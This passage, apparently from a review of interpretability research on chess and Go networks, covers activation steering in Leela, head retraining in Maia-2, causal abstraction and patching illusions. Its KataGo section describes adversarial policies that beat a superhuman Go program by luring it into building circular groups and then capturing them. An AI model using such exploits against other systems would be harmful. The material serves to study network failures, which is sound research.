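$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Here $c(s)$ is the concept's value in the current position, $c(s_m)$ is its value after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move when the lens decodes layer $\ell$. The values are in hundredths of a pawn. A positive change is always good for the player who moves, so a positive change in "opponent threats" means the opponent threatens less.

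Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's own king safety score by 30 and a quiet move raises it by 10. A policy that assigns a probability of 60 percent to the sacrifice and 40 percent to the quiet move has a preference of $0.6 \times (-30) + 0.4 \times 10 = -14$. If the probabilities change to 20 and 80 percent, the preference becomes +2.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers put more emphasis on creating threats and exposing the enemy king. From about layer 11, the emphasis moved towards protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This fits the proposed explanation, but the score evaluates the board after a single move, so it can't distinguish a sacrifice that leads to mate from one that loses a piece for nothing. A layer that rejects more unsound sacrifices would therefore also look more cautious.

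### Steering against caution

The researchers then steered the network with the gradient of this score. They computed how the final policy's preference $\Delta c_L$ responds to small changes in the activations at layer $\ell$, and averaged the result over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares:

$$\mathbf{g} = \mathrm{mean}\left[\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_\ell}\, \Delta c_L\right], \qquad \mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\, n_\ell\, \frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

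The number $n_\ell$ is the average length of a square's activations at that layer. A strength of $\alpha = -0.5$ therefore adds a vector half that long, in the direction that reduces the preference. The vector has 768 numbers and is the same for every square.

This is closely related to the policy gradient steering of Poupart and colleagues. The values $c(s_m)$ and $c(s)$ don't depend on the activations, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

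$$\nabla \Delta c_L = \sum_m \pi_L(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_L(m)$$

It is the same average, with the change in the concept as the reward. The direction makes the network choose certain moves more or less often, whether or not the network internally represents threats or king safety.

The unedited network solved 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The best edit, made at layer 13, reduced the emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats and raised the solve rate to 92.4 percent. The researchers chose the edit's strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, averaging over 200 splits. With the strength fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same edit recovered 71.7 percent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose it.

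The control was 50 random directions, with the strength of each tuned in the same way. The best concept directions did substantially better than the random average. But this comparison favours the concept directions because they are gradients, and the policy is especially sensitive to changes along a gradient. Gradients for other chess concepts are a stricter control. Many of these also improved the solve rate, although three of the four safety-related concepts improved it most.

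### A specific override or general boldness

Removing an override can explain only slightly more than half of the edit's improvement, because it should mainly recover solutions that an earlier layer had found. In the general set, the edit solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gains came from the first group and about 240 from the second.

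A policy could solve more puzzles because it is bolder in general. Puzzle collections contain many positions where a sacrifice or another forcing move wins, so a policy that plays more of these moves should score higher even if it judges them no better. Such moves are even more common in the forgotten puzzles, where 98.3 percent of solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues examined part of this objection by measuring how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles (correlation 0.45). However, three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than expected from this correlation, so the effect is probably more than a preference for captures and checks. The exception was the safety of one's own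 king, which improved the solve rate only in the last layers and reached 90.9 percent. This concept is arguably the most direct measure of caution among the four, so its weaker result counts somewhat against the explanation.

The best evidence for an override comes from steering at layer 2, where increasing the emphasis on exposing the enemy king raised the solve rate to 92.1 percent. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, steering changed the right move's probability only slightly in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. If the edit had made every layer favor bolder moves, the gain should have appeared earlier.

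The edit seems both to weaken a late step that rejects some correct sacrifices and to make the policy more likely to sacrifice in positions where no solution was present. Puzzles where a tempting sacrifice fails and the right move is a quiet defence could separate the two effects. The network would fail more of these puzzles if the edit made sacrifices more likely in general, but its results would not change if the edit only corrected mistaken rejections. The 129 new failures suggest that the edit does more than correct mistaken rejections. Full games against the unedited network would show whether the gain extends beyond puzzles.

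### Mistakes that follow the rating

Leela's mistakes in the forgotten puzzles go against its training target. Maia-2, by contrast, was trained to predict human moves, including blunders. Its input includes the players' ratings, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so one set of weights produces both weak and strong play.

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,147,280 positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating, and keeps predicting that move at every rating above it. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The board and the weights remain the same, so only the rating can explain the change.

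At a low rating, the network might have less information about the position, or it might have the same information and use it differently. To find out which, the researchers trained probes for 172 concepts. Most of these indicate that a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and the rest include forks, pins and exposed kings. In 93.6 percent of the positions, at least one of these concepts needs a response that the high-rating move provides and the low-rating move doesn't.

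The probes averaged about 96 percent accuracy, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93 percent accurate on activations from the lowest. The network therefore represents these concepts in nearly the same way at every rating.

Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. Its convolutional layers process the board without the rating, which enters only in the two transformer blocks that follow and changes how attention combines the convolutional output. If the convolutional layers already make an undefended knight easy to detect, the transformer blocks only have to preserve that information when the rating is low. Probes on the activations entering the first block would show how much was readable before the rating had any effect. The probed concepts also describe only the current board, so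 a low rating might remove information about what happens two moves later without these probes detecting the loss.

### Retraining the last layer

Maia-2's policy head is a single linear layer, which contains 8.2 percent of the network's weights. Jiao and colleagues retrained it and left everything before it unchanged. If $\mathbf{h}_e$ stands for the final activations at rating $e$, the new logits are

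$$\mathbf{z} = W_c\,\mathbf{h}_e + \mathbf{b}_c$$

They trained a separate matrix $W_c$ and vector $\mathbf{b}_c$ for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. In each position, the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the low-rating move was a blunder that did not. The training target was the best move at every rating. Because the activations stayed the same, any probe on them would give the same result before and after training.

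The table shows how often the network chose the best move in new positions, averaged over the 71 concepts. The two steering columns come from a second experiment.

| Rating | Original | Random features steered | Concept features steered | Head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
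| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the difference between low and high ratings. At the ratings where the original network did not yet consistently choose the best move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5 to 8.0 percent.

To test whether the new heads had learned a correction specific to low-rating activations, the researchers trained heads only on activations from the highest rating. At the lowest rating, these heads still chose the best move in 80.0 percent of positions, so most of the improvement doesn't require training on low-rating activations.

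To test whether the heads had simply become better at chess in general, Jiao and colleagues also applied each one to positions for the other concepts. On these positions, the heads did worse on average than the original head at every rating band except the lowest. The researchers take this as evidence that each head uses one concept.

The same result suggests a less interesting explanation. In every training and test position for a concept, responding to it was right. For a concept such as "the opponent's piece on e5 has too few defenders", a head could do well by learning to favour captures on e5. It would then do badly in other positions, as the heads did. A fairer test would include positions where the concept is present but the best move doesn't respond to it. Without them, the head has to learn how to respond to a threat but not when the threat matters most, which is a large part of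 playing well.

### Amplifying sparse features

The second experiment left the head alone and steered sparse features instead. Jiao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of the last feed-forward step. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well they distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied the strengths of up to 20 top features by a factor $\alpha$ between 2 and 20:

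$$f'_j = \alpha f_j$$

The decoder turned the changed features back into activations, which replaced the original output of that step. The researchers used training positions to choose the number of features and the factor for each concept and rating. In the lowest band, best-move accuracy rose from 14.4 to 42.7 percent, so the existing head can select many of the best moves when the relevant features are stronger. The probes' accuracy changed by only 0.86 percentage points on average, so the edit hardly affected how well they could read the concepts.

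Accuracy reached only 16.3 percent with randomly chosen features, but this control may be too weak. Few features are active in any one position, and multiplying an inactive feature by 20 leaves it at zero, so many random edits may have changed almost nothing. The concept features were much more likely to be active because the researchers selected them for positions of this kind. Amplifying random features that are active in the same position, with similar strengths, would separate the effect of the concept from the effect of making a large change.

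### Where the difference arises

Jiao and colleagues point out that success at the output layer doesn't mean the original difference arose there. The policy head is the same for all ratings and doesn't receive the rating as input, so if it gives different moves for the same board, the activations it receives must differ. The rating must therefore act earlier, in the transformer blocks.

A new head can compensate for a change that happened earlier in the network. Suppose the final activations are $(3, 2)$ at a high rating and $(3, 0)$ at a low one. The original head uses the second number as the logit for defending a piece and always gives the blunder a logit of 1, so the network defends at the high rating and blunders at the low one. With a retrained head that uses the first number instead, the network defends at both ratings, even though the blunder was caused by whatever changed the second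 number from 2 to 0.

In Litman's ablations of Maia-3, which has eight layers, deeper attention heads became more important for every type of move tested as the rating rose. For blunders, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers even as the moves became less probable, so the shift doesn't just reflect growing confidence in a move. The rating therefore changes the computation across several layers of Maia-3. Nobody has done the same ablations in Maia-2, whose two transformer blocks leave less room for such a shift. Patching activations between a low-rating and a high-rating run on the same board, one block at a time, could show where Maia-2's choice of move changes.

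## Judging whether a successful edit shows understanding

When Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's policy head, they corrected many blunders without finding out what had caused them. An edit to the activations can also succeed without showing how the network normally chooses its move. Researchers disagree about how much a successful edit shows, partly because they use words like "represents" and "encodes" to make several different claims.

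### Five claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it in new positions, and does worse on the raw input and on an untrained network | Later layers may ignore it |
| This location matters for this behaviour | Patching or ablating it changes the behaviour more than the same edit elsewhere | The location may carry something else |
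| This edit controls the output | Chosen edits produce the intended changes, and matched random edits don't | The edit may work through a route the network never uses |
| The network uses the variable as described | Realistic edits change whatever depends on the variable and leave the rest alone | The description may hold only in the tested positions |
| The description predicts new behaviour | Researchers state a prediction first, then test it on a new kind of position or edit | Another description may predict the same thing |

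A claim lower in the table doesn't always imply the ones above it. In Sokoban, one probe predicted the player's direction fairly well, but edits along the probe's vector rarely changed the move, so the first claim held without the third. Du's prediction about the pass move came from reading the weights, so it supports the fifth claim without any edit to the activations.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether A and B go together. The middle rung, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

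One paper surveyed 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers, using a language model to compare each claim's wording with the method behind it. In 53.5 percent of cases, a reader could take the wording to claim more than the method supports. A typical example is a patching result described as "the circuit" for a task. The percentage is rough, because seven language models given identical instructions produced figures between 34 and 66 percent. It also measures wording, not whether the findings are right. The vocabulary itself is unsettled. The survey's instructions put the word "encodes" on the top rung, while the checklist in the same paper puts it on the lowest.

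Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. Claims about a single run of a policy network are easier to check, because researchers can run the same position with and without an edit and compare the moves. Deciding what the edited activations represent is harder. To test whether the network would have captured a pawn if it had represented the pawn as undefended, researchers must first know which activations represent the pawn as undefended.

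### Matching an edit to an explanation

Causal abstraction turns this into a test. Researchers write their explanation as a small program with named variables and specify which activations correspond to each variable. They then make the same change in the program and in the network:

1. Choose two positions, $x$ and $s$.
2. Run the network on $x$, but replace the activations for the variable $V$ with those from $s$.
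3. Run the program on $x$, but give $V$ the value it has on $s$.
4. Check whether the network and the program choose the same move.

If $N$ is the network, $A$ the program and $\mathbf{h}_V$ the activations for $V$, the score is the share of pairs for which

$$N\big(x;\ \mathbf{h}_V \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_V(s)\big) = A\big(x;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

Suppose the explanation is that a network captures a certain piece if the piece is undefended, unless it can give checkmate. Changing the variable "defended" should then have these effects:

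| Checkmate available | Defended on this board | Defended on the other board | Expected move after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Capture |
| No | No | Yes | Something else |
| No | No | No | Capture |
| Yes | Yes | No | Checkmate |

Activations that carried a general tendency to capture could pass the tests in the first three rows. They would fail the last one if the edit made the network capture instead of giving mate. Du's test of channel 118 was equivalent to a single row, because it only inserted a ladder breaker into boards that had none.

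### A standard that Othello-GPT meets

Othello is the best case for treating successful edits as evidence of understanding. The program has one variable for each square and works out the legal moves from these variables. After an edit to a square, Othello-GPT's predictions nearly always match the moves the program would list.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that this amounts to understanding in a limited but genuine sense. A system understands a property of something else, on this account, if it meets four conditions:

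- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the other thing.
- The model keeps track of the property without memorising examples.
- Fixed rules connect the terms of the model to the things they stand for.
- The system can use the model to work out facts about the property.

Freeborn defines memorising through compression. Let $L(D)$ be the length of the shortest plain listing of the data, $L(H)$ the length of a hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis captures a regularity only if

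$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

A lookup table fails this condition because it grows with every new example.

Othello-GPT meets the first condition because its activations encode the state of the board, and the second because it succeeds with an opening missing from its training data. For the third, each input symbol stands for a move to a particular square, and probes connect the activations to the state of each square. For the fourth, Freeborn relies on the edits, especially those that produce boards no game can reach, because the model's responses to them are hard to explain as recalled move patterns.

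The standard is deliberately modest. It allows degrees of understanding and doesn't require the model to rely on a few general principles, so the many local rules that Singh and colleagues found in Othello-GPT's neurons could satisfy it. Freeborn also infers compression from the model's success on new games instead of measuring it.

Another of Freeborn's examples illustrates a stricter standard for understanding. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from 60 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got almost all the training sums right and most of the others wrong. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly the same level, and its outputs then followed a pattern that fits a single rule. Freeborn thinks deep networks seldom reach this point and that their understanding is usually "fractured", meaning it consists of many locally reliable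 but unconnected regularities.

### Control without an explanation

The case against treating a successful edit as evidence of understanding is that steering shows only that researchers can control the output. If adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the activations changes the output as $\alpha$ varies, then $\mathbf{v}$ is what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. Saying that the network represents the concept also requires that $\mathbf{v}$ correspond to a variable the network itself uses to compute its output. Successful steering doesn't establish this, because the direction might combine several concepts, many other directions might work equally well, or the edit might exploit a shortcut.

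To support the further claim, they ask for evidence that the direction works in new settings, that its effects are specific, and that edits combine as the explanation predicts. Several directions in earlier sections don't meet all of these criteria. The cheese vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was in nearly the same place, and the steering directions for forks, pins and skewers each improved performance on puzzles for the other two tactics.

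Someone who only wants a chess network to solve more puzzles may be satisfied with an edit that works, without knowing why it helps. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school of interpretability that judges methods by their results on well-chosen tasks. They respond that good results on one set of tasks carry over to others only if they rule out explanations that would fail on those other tasks. The puzzle scores of the steered Leela network, for example, did not rule out the possibility that steering had simply made the network bolder in general.

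Finding where a network holds information and finding where to change it are also different problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for facts in language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located each fact by corrupting the input and checking which layer's original activations, when restored, brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights of different layers to change the facts. Knowing where a fact was located didn't help them choose which layer to edit. This may be because information passes through many layers, so a change before or after the layer where a fact was located can still alter the output. Davis and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in chess, where edits worked best in layers earlier than those where the probes were most accurate.

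Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of an edit down into three factors. They studied language models, but the mathematics applies to any network that ends in a softmax. Let $\mathbf{r}$ mark the moves that express a concept with a 1 and all others with a 0, and let $J\mathbf{v}$ be the change in the logits that a small edit $\mathbf{v}$ causes. The total probability of the marked moves then changes by about

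$$\sigma_p(J\mathbf{v}) \cdot \sigma_p(\mathbf{r}) \cdot \mathrm{Corr}_p(\mathbf{r},\, J\mathbf{v})$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and the correlation, with each move weighted by its probability. The first factor measures how strongly the edit affects the logits at all. The second depends on how much probability the marked moves already have, and the third on whether the edit favours those moves or others.

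Suppose an edit adds 0.1 to the logit of every capture. If captures had a total probability of 50 percent before the edit, that probability rises by about 2.5 percentage points. If they had 1 percent, it rises by only 0.1 points. Measuring the change in log-odds removes this source of variation, but the other two factors remain.

In tests on four language models and 50 concepts, an edit's effect was 84 percent smaller when the first factor was low and 95 percent smaller when the second was low. When the third was low, the same direction could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. These factors varied between texts, so how well a direction controls a concept depends on the text. A failed edit is therefore also weak evidence about whether a network uses a concept, because the chosen direction may be unable to influence that concept in that context.

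### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction lets researchers choose how the program's variables correspond to activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be any nonlinear function, however complicated, then any network can be mapped to any program, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They also constructed mappings that gave language models with random weights a perfect score on a language task that those models couldn't perform.

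A sufficiently flexible mapping between a network's activations and a program's variables can do the computation itself. The activations usually still distinguish one input from another, so the mapping can compute a variable's value from them. It can also find activations that lead to whatever output the program requires. The match between network and program then reflects what the mapping can compute, not what the network does. This is one reason the linear probes for Othello-GPT are better evidence than the earlier nonlinear ones.

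### An edit through an unused pathway

Restricting the mapping to a single direction doesn't fully solve the problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching along one direction can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on real inputs.

Take a layer with two activations, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers never read it. The second is 0 on every real input, but the output would respond if it changed. A researcher patches along the direction $(1, 1)$, taking the new value from an input without the concept, $(-1, 0)$, and inserting it into a run with the concept, $(1, 0)$. With $\mathbf{d} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result is

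$$(1, 0) + \big[\big((-1, 0) - (1, 0)\big)\cdot\mathbf{d}\big]\,\mathbf{d} = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The output changes because $b$ goes from 0 to −1. The patch detects the concept through $a$ and affects the output through $b$, although the network does not connect the two.

An edit can even produce the correct output without changing the concept information that the network uses. Suppose we add a third activation, $c$, which also tracks the concept, and the network's output is $2b + c$. Without any edit, the output is 1 when the concept is present, from $(1, 0, 1)$, and −1 when it is absent, from $(-1, 0, -1)$. Patching the first input along $(1, 1, 0)$ gives $(0, -1, 1)$, so the output is $-2 + 1 = -1$. This is the correct output for an input without the concept, but $c$ is still 1, its value when the concept is present.

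Patching the parts separately shows the problem. Replacing only $a$ leaves the output at 1. Replacing only $b$ does too, because both inputs have $b = 0$. Replacing only $c$ changes the output to −1. The paper concludes that patching along directions needs additional evidence like this, not that it is unfit for interpretability.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected that the paper's definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. They didn't dispute that the examples were useful.

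A direction isn't flawed just because it includes a component that later layers ignore. Suppose that real inputs produce $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and that the output depends only on $b$. Patching along $(1, 1)$ then reproduces the second input's activations exactly. Later layers ignore $a$, but the edit still works through $b$, the activation that the network normally uses. In the first example, the edit was misleading because $b$ never varies on real inputs.

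### Activations the network never produces

The edited activations in the first example, $(0, -1)$, don't occur on any real input. Checking each activation's normal range would catch this, because $b$ is never −1 on real inputs. But the result depends on which directions one measures. Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two real inputs have the values $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, -0.71)$, and the edited activations have $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each number is within its normal range, and only the combination is new. Liu and Chen's checks were unreliable in this situation.

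An edit can be informative even when it puts the network in an unusual state. The Othello edits to impossible boards also create activations that no game produces, but a malfunctioning network would be unlikely to output exactly the moves that are legal on those boards. A drop in the probability of one chess move is much easier to produce by accident.

The choice of replacement can also decide the conclusion. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, demonstrated this with a language model that had learned to play chess. Before writing its move, the model produces several "latent thoughts", which are internal vectors that it feeds back to itself as input instead of words. Many researchers assume that such vectors work like a scratchpad. Because a single type of intervention is weak evidence, Kshirsagar tested the model under six conditions, before and after a final stage of reinforcement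 learning. Without any disturbance, 48 percent of its moves were legal before that stage and 61 percent after it. The conditions included these edits:

| Edit to the latent thoughts | Effect on legal moves after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Replace all with one fixed vector | No detectable change |
| Replace with random noise of matching size | No detectable change |
| Remove | Small fall |
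| Remove, but keep the input's length | Small fall |
| Replace with exact zeros | Collapse to 9 percent |

The first two rows suggest that the model hardly uses the content of its latent thoughts, since a fixed vector contains no information about the position. Someone who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model depends heavily on those thoughts, but zeros probably do damage because they differ from anything the model normally receives. Before reinforcement learning, zeros reduced legal moves to 1 percent, so the training made the model more robust to them. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is mostly in the weights.

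The experiment used a language model that plays poorly, and mainly measured whether its moves were legal. The content of the latent thoughts might matter more in a stronger player or for choosing between legal moves. The experiment still shows why "ablation destroyed the behaviour" is an incomplete result unless researchers also report what replaced the original activations.

### KataGo and circular groups

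A good account of a network should predict where it will fail. The Go program KataGo is a demanding test because it plays far better than any human but has a weakness that beginners can understand. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it won all 1,000 games against KataGo's policy without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

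The opponent lets KataGo build a large group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and beat several strong programs with it.

To see what happens inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared positions containing a complete loop with versions in which changing or moving one or two stones had broken it. These changes hardly affected the state of the game, but they greatly changed KataGo's evaluation. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly between the paired positions over the whole board. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version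 trained on such positions. In a control pair, where the loop was already broken on both boards, these channels showed nothing unusual.

These pairs are well matched, but Wang and colleagues did not edit the channels, so the result supports only the first of the five claims, that something related to the loop is present in layer 26. The channels might represent the loop or a consequence of it, such as a changed estimate of who is winning, which would also differ across the whole board. Wang and colleagues warn that the channels may not be the root cause. On loop positions, the original and retrained versions of KataGo already diverge sharply around layer 21.

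KataGo's creator, David Wu, has proposed an explanation for the error. Because convolutions are local, the network could count a group's liberties (adjacent empty points) by passing running totals along the stones. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has one more liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west. This works for any group whose stones branch like a tree. In a loop, the total returns to its starting point and the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties would appear to have six after another lap and nine after the next, so it would look safe.

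Counting correctly would require a record of which points the total already includes. Wu estimates that large loops matter in fewer than 0.1 percent of normal games, so the network gains little by learning the more complicated method. He was more than 70 percent confident that this is broadly right, but said he had no "explicit evidence or confirmation".

Wu also suspects that KataGo miscounts eyes, the empty points that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is normally safe whatever surrounds it, because the opponent can't fill both. Counting one eye twice should make a doomed group look completely safe. Extra liberties have a less predictable effect because their value depends on the surrounding groups, so he recommends that researchers look for eye counting first.

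Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Breaking the loop consistently removes the error, even when the inner group remains surrounded. Wu found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero and two other programs, which also use convolutions. These observations show that loops matter, but a different faulty method could also fail on loops.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested the role of convolutions by training a Go program that uses a transformer instead. It reached professional strength but still lost to attacks with circular groups. They conclude that convolutions are not the cause and suspect training by self-play. Wu had said beforehand that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. The result shows that the weakness can occur without convolutions, but a transformer might learn the same kind of running total if its training games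 contain too few loops to correct it.

Retraining has not removed the weakness either. KataGo's developers added positions with loops to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, one of which used a larger, more elongated loop to win 56 percent of games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move. They infer that the programs fail to represent circular shapes. The games show that the programs don't respond correctly to these shapes, but the differences in layer 26 suggest that information about the loop is present in some form.

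None of these studies confirms its account of the network's internal workings by editing the network. Du mentioned in 2023 that one group had looked into a related liberty-counting problem but made little progress.

### From control to explanation

The miscounting hypothesis is specific enough to show which checks would turn a successful edit into support for an explanation. Suppose researchers found a direction that makes KataGo defend its loop in time. By itself, this would establish control. The following checks would go further:

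1. **Predict the values.** A probe fitted to the liberties of ordinary groups should read too high a number on a loop and the correct number once the loop is broken. The same applies to a probe for eyes.
2. **Edit in both directions.** Lowering the count on a loop to its true value should make KataGo defend. Raising the count on an ordinary group in danger should make it neglect that group.
3. **Use realistic values and several kinds of edit.** The inserted activations should come from real groups with the intended count. Patching the components of the direction separately would reveal a dormant pathway like the one in the example above.
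4. **Check what should stay the same.** The edit shouldn't alter the counts of other groups or make KataGo play defensively all over the board. Random edits that change the policy by the same amount should not reproduce the effect.
5. **Interrupt the proposed process.** If running totals circulate, stopping them at one point of the loop should bring the count down in later layers, even though the stones on the board still form a loop.
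6. **Test a rival explanation.** If the layer 26 channels carry only an estimate of who is winning, editing them should change KataGo's evaluation but leave the liberty counts alone.
7. **Predict failures on new positions.** Researchers should state in advance which loops will still deceive a retrained network.

The fifth check separates Wu's hypothesis from the simpler idea that KataGo overrates loops for some other reason. The attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained already provide test cases for the seventh check, since some of their loops defeat a retrained network and others no longer do. The differences between these loops look minor to people, so an account that could sort the loops correctly from the network's activations would have to capture something about how the network judges them.
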